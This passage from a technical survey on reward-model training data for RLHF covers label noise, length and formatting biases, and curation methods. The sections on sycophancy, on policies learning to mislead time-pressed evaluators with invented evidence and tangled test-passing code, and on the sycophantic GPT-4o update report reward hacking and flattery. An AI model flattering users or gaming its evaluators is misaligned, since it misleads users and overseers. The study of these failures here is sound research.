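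More data also made the models less reliant on length. Early in training, they were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose slowly in the shorter-answer cases, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, and held steady in the others. More data could correct the early bias towards longer answers because the votes included many cases where the shorter answer was preferred.

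On general preference judgements by people or by GPT-4, however, more data brought no improvement at any model size. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, scores on one automated benchmark, AlpacaEval, peaked at 0.6 million pairs, while scores on another, Arena-Hard, kept rising until 10 million. The selected responses became shorter as training went on. Arena-Hard's instructions call for concise answers, while AlpacaEval's scores favour long ones unless corrected for length. Extra votes brought the reward model closer to StackExchange voters' preferences, which helped only where the judge shared them.

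The source of the data mattered as well. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site scored 84.4 on the RewardBench benchmark with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating public preference pairs was no substitute for curating them.

### Why low average error is not enough

More comparisons usually lower a reward model's average error, but Liu and colleagues point out that the result of optimisation depends instead on the model's error on the responses that optimisation selects.

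Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model is exactly right about every response except one. That response is worthless, but the model scores it 1, higher than any other response. If the starting policy writes it once in 10,000 times, the mean squared error is 0.0001, and an ordinary test set would probably not contain it. Best-of-n sampling selects this response whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens in 0.1% of cases with 10 candidates and 63% with 10,000.

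In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give a general bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good response. The second grows as √(n × mean squared error), because a larger set is also more likely to include a badly overrated response. They also prove that in some cases best-of-n does lose about as much as the second term.

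Their analysis also identifies when a low average error is enough. For any new policy,

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the starting policy)

C measures coverage. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. If the new policy at most doubles the probability of any response, C is at most 2. In the example above, the average error on the new policy's responses is then at most 0.014, so the reward model is safe to use. If the new policy always gives the overrated response, C is 10,000 and the bound rises to 1, which equals the actual error. A low average error on the starting policy's responses therefore guarantees a good result only if the new policy mostly writes responses that the starting policy already wrote reasonably often.

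The coverage needed depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives bounds for two approaches. Maximising the learned reward requires data covering every policy the reward model might favour. Marking down uncertain scores requires data covering only the best policy, but is harder to implement.

The bound on best-of-n leads to the same rate of growth as the advice to let K grow with log M, though by a quite different argument. In simple statistical models, ten times as many comparisons cut the mean squared error to a tenth. Since the harmful term depends on n times that error, the developer could then use ten times as many candidates at the same risk.

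Both arguments assume that data is collected without looking for the reward model's mistakes. In the example, a developer who samples responses at random needs about 10,000 draws to see the overrated one once, but a developer who already knows about it can add a comparison between it and a better response to the data. The logarithmic law assumes that nobody chooses pairs this way, so it limits what undirected data collection can achieve but doesn't show how much targeted comparisons can add.

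### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose each label has the same chance e of being flipped, whatever the responses contain. The observed preference rate for a pair is then

observed rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

If 90% of people prefer response A and a quarter of the labels are flipped, 70% of the labels still favour A. The fitted difference in scores falls from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still ranks higher. Flipping labels at random preserves the order of every pair as long as fewer than half are flipped. With enough labels, a reward model can therefore recover the correct ranking from very noisy data.

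*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' benchmark accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of the training labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. Its accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat comparisons than on safety, so cleaner labels may help more with hard judgements.

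Random errors still increase the number of labels needed. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the difference between the observed rate and 50%, so a close pair needs about four times as many labels for the same certainty. If the only effect of noise were to cut 300,000 comparisons to an effective 75,000, √(log M) would fall by only about 6%. This rough calculation suggests why random noise often seems to do little harm, and why removing it may bring only a modest gain.

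Benchmark accuracy can understate the harm from noisy labels, however, because it does not measure what happens under heavy optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with smaller open models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. When they averaged the scores of five reward models, best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates showed no overoptimisation with clean labels but did with noisy ones. They chose 25% to imitate human annotators, who typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. A 25% error rate is towards the noisy end of that range, since two annotators who each independently mislabel a quarter of the pairs would agree only 62.5% of the time.

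Real errors are also less evenly spread than coin flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. This uneven noise is still fairly harmless if annotators are right more often than not on every kind of pair. Errors are more harmful when they favour a particular kind of response, for example when tired annotators choose the more confident of two answers without checking either.

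Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use arithmetic to show why errors in a consistent direction do not average out, and why more data of the same kind makes them easier to learn. They suggest that distressing or exhausting work may shift annotators' preferences, perhaps towards responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels came from people in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, that response would be chosen 53% of the time in a pair that would otherwise split evenly. With 100 labels, this 3-point shift is smaller than the sampling error of 5 points. With 10,000 labels, the sampling error is only half a point, so a reward model can learn the shift reliably.

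A rate of 53% gives the validating response a score advantage of only 0.12, but optimisation with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02) then multiplies its odds against the other response by about 400. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and checking whether they agree might not reveal it, since they could all lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration and have not measured such a shift in real preference data.

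## How biases in the comparisons become exploits

A consistent bias can grow at each step from annotator to dataset to reward model to policy. Suppose annotators compare responses of equal quality, and only a fifth of the labels come from people who pick the longer response without reading closely. If the other labels split evenly, the longer response wins 60% of the time (20% plus half of 80%).

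The two responses in each pair are equally good, so either label is defensible, and a reviewer could detect the bias only by looking at all the labels together.

A reward model fits these labels best when it scores the longer response ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points above the shorter one. Learning this preference raises the model's accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind from 50% to 60%, so the bias looks like an improvement on the usual test.

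Optimisation then enlarges the bias. Under the exact solution of KL-penalised training, a lead of 0.405 multiplies the longer response's odds by exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). If the starting policy writes both responses equally often, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Odds in favour of the longer response | Share of longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
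| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

With β = 1 the policy only reproduces the annotators' habit. With β = 0.1 it almost always writes the longer response.

So far, the extra length wastes the reader's time but doesn't lower quality. Now suppose the shorter response is slightly better, and people would choose it 55% of the time if the lengths were equal. That advantage is worth ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201 points, less than the 0.405 for length. The longer, worse response therefore scores 0.205 points higher, and with β = 0.1 the policy favours it by nearly 8 to 1. If the reward model also adds 0.405 points for each further step in length, beyond the lengths annotators saw, then length alone multiplies the odds of a response three steps longer by about 190,000.

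### Length

Length was the first bias for which researchers measured this chain in detail. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by StackExchange votes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, one under instructions to be unhelpful, so no person labelled the pairs. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

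| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
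| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, responses of similar length scored hardly better after training, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer responses. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, probably because responses there were already close to the length limit.

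The policies in the last row of the table were trained without a learned reward model. Their reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length, yet they did about as well as the others. The judges were *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated annotators, which may favour longer responses, but such a bias cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty led this policy to write more descriptive answers instead of padding them.

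In WebGPT's comparisons, the longer response won only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ordered each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so it learned little from them. The pairs it ordered confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter response had won. The model learned length before subtler features because length is easy to detect.

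One remedy is to delete pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. This removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. The WebGPT model had evidently learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing still helped on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens) and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Length balancing therefore works when the remaining data contain something else for the model to learn. Even then, removing one bias can strengthen another, and a later section describes a case where correcting for length led to overconfidence.

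### Lists and bold text

The two responses in a pair usually differ in length, so most pairs give some evidence about whether length matters. Formatting can be much rarer, in which case a few pairs can determine how the reward model scores it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone ("Sure, I can help with that!").

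They first counted these features in existing data. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two language models, 38.8% of preferred responses contained a list, against 31.7% of the others. GPT-4 favoured such features more strongly than people did. In its comparisons for the AlpacaEval benchmark, 42.8% of preferred responses used bold text, against 16.8% of the others. It also favoured emoji and links, which people did not.

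Such counts cannot separate formatting from quality, since better models may also format more. The researchers therefore took responses with a given feature and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text in 89.5% of pairs and emoji in 86.75%. The open reward model ArmoRM preferred bold text in 98% of pairs but was almost neutral on lists, at 50.5%.

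To find how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference, they started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset from which they had removed every pair containing bold text or lists. They then added small numbers of pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
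|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists, partly because of how the Bradley-Terry loss works. If a feature wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs, its best weight is 0.405, but if it wins all of them, a larger weight always lowers the loss, so the weight keeps growing until training stops. The design also made the effect as large as possible, because the rest of the dataset contained no bold text or lists. In a dataset with thousands of lists on both sides, 100 biased pairs would probably do much less. The experiment is therefore most relevant to rare features, where a few careless labels may be the reward model's only evidence.

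The researchers then trained policies against a reward model that had learned both biases from data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The starting policy used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. DPO on responses written by the starting policy raised bold to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%. PPO raised them to 22.7% and 46.9%, and three rounds of DPO, with the policy writing new responses for each round, raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%. The last two methods increase formatting more because the reward model keeps scoring new responses, so each increase can earn reward and lead to another.

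Not all of this increase came from the added pairs. In a separate experiment starting from a different policy, even the reward model without added pairs made bold text and lists more common. The policies did not become less capable. After three rounds of DPO, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and coding scores hardly changed. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, but some of that gain may have come from GPT-4, the judge, rewarding bold text.

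Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest form of curation, deleting every pair that contains the formatting, which they call passive filtering. It made the reward model nearly neutral, with preferences of 49.0% for bold text and 52.5% for lists, but it removed 57% of the pairs. Accuracy on the harder chat comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark fell from 71.4% to 64.4%, and accuracy on safety fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. In the injection experiment, a similarly filtered dataset still left a 57.5% preference for bold text, although with 200 test pairs that is only about two standard errors from neutral. The researchers conclude that filtering is not enough and instead change the training objective so that a separate output absorbs the effect of formatting.

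The results support this, though the main objection to filtering is its cost. Filtering also leaves the reward model with no examples in which formatting is irrelevant, so its scores for formatted responses depend on whatever it learned elsewhere, which a policy can exploit.

### Vagueness, jargon and flattery

Length and formatting are easy to count, but detecting other biases requires reading the response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 responses to increase it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority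 choice counted as the human preference.

Four open reward models trained on the same public collection disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon and was lowest for structure, at roughly 15%. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people liked it about as much. The models chose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people.

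The disagreement figures are hard to interpret because the annotators often disagreed with each other too. The paper scores their agreement as 1 when all three chose the same response and 2/3 when two did. Choosing at random between the two responses would give an average of 75%, and the annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. They could also vote for a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance, but their verdicts on individual pairs were clearly noisy for these two features, so a reward model that contradicts one has not necessarily made a mistake. The overall preference rates are more reliable, since noise would push them towards 50% and people chose the padded version much less often than that. The result for vagueness is the strongest, with annotator agreement of 85.7%, although the three annotators there were the researchers.

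The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the models' training pairs. Annotators had preferred the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. By the same arithmetic as in the length example, with β = 0.1 and everything else equal, a 65.5% preference gives odds of about 600 to 1, and a 54.4% preference gives about 6 to 1.

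The training data explain some of the biases better than others. The imbalance in the data is large for structure, and the models' preference for it matches people's. The imbalance is small for jargon, so the reward models must have amplified it, much as the WebGPT model did with length. The labels do not obviously explain the bias toward vagueness, because vagueness was related to human choices in about the same way in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people preferred specific answers. The models may have been rewarding something that accompanies vagueness. In the paper's example, the vague answer has a long series of labelled headings, which looks like structure. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

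These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the models without the imbalances to confirm the cause. But they reduced several of the biases by adding rewritten pairs to the training data, a method described in a later section.

Replacing human annotators with language models would not have avoided the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while human annotators preferred it in about half.

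### Errors that annotators share

A comparison between reward models and people can reveal a bias only if people do not share it. Checking whether annotators agree can miss a shared bias too, as the previous section noted, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each annotator independently has a probability a of choosing the better response in a certain kind of pair. The chance that two annotators agree is

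agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two labellers judge a pair independently and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which has the same value for a and for 1 − a. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which is what the formula gives whether each labeller is right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time. Labellers could be wrong that often on one kind of pair, such as a confident false answer against a hesitant true one, though they are unlikely to be across a whole dataset.

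Collecting more labels for each pair makes this worse. If each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the wrong response, a majority of five chooses it 94% of the time. The dataset then looks cleaner, and a reward model that learns the error does well on held-out labels that contain the same error. The mistake can only be exposed by information from outside the labelling process, such as a known correct answer or the judgement of an expert with more time.

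### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a likely shared error, because people tend to like hearing that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the human choice from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

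Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but at β = 0.1, optimisation turns a 56% win rate in otherwise equal pairs into odds of about 11 to 1.

Real optimisation gave more mixed results than this arithmetic would suggest. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The reward model rewarded many qualities, some of which worked against flattery. Still, best-of-n sampling with this reward model selected less truthful responses than it did when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. The reward model could therefore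 rank more truthful responses higher, but did not always do so without that request. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

This analysis did not account for whether the user was right, and agreeing with a correct statement is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its ratings matched human judgements on about 92% of test examples. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gaps below show how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable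 one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

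Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the length example. In HH-RLHF, much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery, and that the effect depends on who labels, which claims come up and what the instructions ask for.

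That weakens the simplest explanation of sycophancy but does not make the data safe. The researchers point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons, and a reward model can still learn that agreement itself is good. Agreement is easy to detect from the text, while judging validity often takes outside knowledge, so the model may well learn to reward agreement instead, as it did with length. They suggest checking how often agreement wins for valid and invalid claims separately, and reweighting the data where the balance is wrong.

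### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy that exploits errors that annotators share could become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy wrote programs. They trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one built on human judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

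In one study, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 paid students had ten minutes to judge each program. After PPO training, they approved more of the model's output, but its correctness barely improved.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
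| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before PPO | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after PPO | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time after PPO as before, using the full three minutes for questions in both cases and slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. The trained policies invented more believable evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be fooled in the same way. When they trained policies on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less.

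A later examination of the code casts doubt on how much of this would occur under ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the question-answering reward models never received the passage, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the opening of the passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, that opening lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training could therefore teach the policy to sound right, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

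Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer policy model that reasoned step by step and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They do not count this as reward hacking, though it would still qualify under the broader definition, which includes raising the proxy reward without improving the response. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also lack time to check long sources.

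The human results from Wen and colleagues still show that when neither the labels nor the reward model can depend on the truth, optimisation rewards whatever persuades, and people under time pressure do not notice. They are weak evidence that the same happens when annotators and reward models have the information they need to check an answer. In data curation, a comparison on a question of fact is therefore worth little unless the annotator could see the relevant source, and the reward model needs to see it too.

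### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the problems had led OpenAI to change the model's system prompt, and on 28 April it began reverting to the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

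The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although users rate one response at a time instead of comparing two, their ratings can carry the same kind of bias as preference pairs. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer.

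In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Its account gives no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode does not show that thumbs-up data alone caused the problem. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

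OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good before release, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This trial could not independently check the ratings, because both measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

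The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the measured results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases, in which users could comment directly. It said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback for training, so that long-term satisfaction would count more.

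## Selecting, checking and relabelling comparisons

Developers can improve a comparison dataset by having annotators label it more carefully, removing pairs with unreliable labels, or reversing labels that mark the worse answer as better. Most researchers judge the result by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is only indirect evidence of how it will behave under optimisation. Fewer also train a policy and judge its answers.

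### Written rules and more annotators

Annotators with different standards give conflicting labels to similar pairs. A written protocol reduces these conflicts by settling in advance what counts as better.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs collected by the chip company Nvidia. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also clarified the guidelines as problems came up, for example by explaining how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The annotation company removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped the pairs on which annotators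 still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings.

Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the final filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this rise comes simply from keeping the ratings that agree most. If five people each labelled a pair by tossing a coin, at least three labels would match, so keeping the three that agree most would always give perfect agreement. HelpSteer2's finer rating scale weakens this effect, but agreement among selected ratings still overstates how reliable the annotators were.

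A more useful sign of quality is how strongly the ratings favour long responses. In the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response, verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. In HelpSteer2 the correlation was 0.06, so a reward model trained on it is less likely to learn to prefer longer responses. Stricter annotation may not be the only cause of the drop, since stronger models wrote the newer responses.

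A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on the RewardBench benchmark. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset more than ten times larger than HelpSteer2, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. These figures measure test accuracy, and HelpSteer2's higher score reflects better responses in the dataset as well as better labels.

Adding annotators cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, but recruiting annotators with more expertise may prevent it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses. Nvidia's contractors recruited people with relevant degrees to judge answers to science questions, people with software engineering experience to judge code, and fluent speakers to judge responses in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people rated how much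 better one response in each pair was and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

A protocol can also introduce a bias. Following the guidelines for code, annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code pairs scored 94.0% on the easy part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the correct response is also the longer or more heavily formatted one. On the hard part, where the incorrect response has that advantage, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style instructions explain the high score on the easy part. Good comments do matter in real software, but a policy trained against such a reward model could earn a higher reward by adding them to code that doesn't work.

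### Dropping pairs with small score differences

Even careful annotators will split on two responses of similar quality. A single label hides this, because a pair that people would judge 55 to 45 gets the same kind of label as one they would judge 99 to 1. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose dropping the close pairs. They first train a reward model on the whole dataset and use it to compute each pair's preference difference:

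PD = |r(A) − r(B)|

They then sort the pairs by this number, keep those with the largest differences, and train a new reward model on them.

Their justification compares two losses. Let p be the share of people who would prefer response A, and d the difference r(A) − r(B). If the true share were known, the loss for the pair would be

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

With a single label for A, the loss is −log σ(d). The two differ by (1 − p) × d, ignoring the sign. Lin and colleagues write the average squared gap across a dataset as

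[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of d²

and conclude that the best training pairs have values of p that are high and similar to one another.

This formula treats p and d as unrelated, but the filter uses d to estimate p. If the reward model's scores are right, d = log(p / (1 − p)), and the gap for a single pair is zero at p = 50%, rises to about 0.28 near p = 78%, and falls to 0.05 at p = 99%. By this measure the closest pairs do no harm, so the derivation does not justify dropping them.

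A simpler reason, based on the experiments, is that labels on close pairs are often wrong. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. It agreed with the dataset's label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained only on the closest pairs did worse than chance on held-out comparisons.

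The main results, shown in the table, are the optimised policies' win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. For the two kinds of subset, the table shows the best result among several sizes.

| Policy and training method | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered subset | Share kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
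| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement. The table probably overstates the gains somewhat, since the researchers chose the best subset size after seeing the results. With Mistral, a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Still, the filtered subset did best in all four cases.

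Heavier filtering tended to reduce the benefit, and performance generally fell when less than 50% to 60% of the data remained. The researchers suspect that the reward model was then learning an oversimplified preference.

The filter also ignores the sign of the difference, so it keeps a mislabelled pair if the first reward model scores the rejected response much higher. It could also strengthen a model's reliance on a spurious feature. The WebGPT reward model, for example, was most confident on pairs where length determined its preference, and this filter would have kept them. Lin and colleagues tested their Llama 2 reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted preferences. The models trained on filtered data showed these preferences slightly less overall, though the results fluctuated with the amount of data kept.

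### Removing a label or reversing it

When a check suggests that a label is wrong, a developer can remove the pair or reverse the label. Removing pairs usually worked better in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a comparison of 13 cleaning methods, even though reversing labels keeps more data. Yeh and Li trained 8-billion-parameter policies with DPO on cleaned versions of four public datasets and scored the policies' responses with a separate reward model. One cleaning method used GPT-4o to check each label. Another treated a label as wrong if most of six public reward models gave the rejected response a higher score than the preferred one.

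| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o check, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o check, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing comparisons by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. The reward model that scored the policies may share some errors with the six used for the vote, but evaluation with GPT-4o gave similar results. GPT-4o rated the resulting policies at least as good as those trained on uncleaned data on 65% to 77% of prompts. Reversing the same labels, instead of removing the comparisons, left the policy worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets.

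The reason is probably that the checks were not accurate enough. Suppose a share q of the flagged labels are wrong. Reversing every flagged label corrects those but makes the rest wrong, so the flagged group has an error rate of 1 − q. For judging a close pair, a label with error rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. If q is 60%, a reversed label has a 40% chance of being wrong and is worth only 4% of a clean label. If q is 92%, it is worth 71%. This calculation assumes random errors. If the check wrongly flags one kind of response more often than others, reversing those labels adds a new bias, which can easily outweigh the small benefit when q is near 60%.

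### A small dataset chosen from a large one

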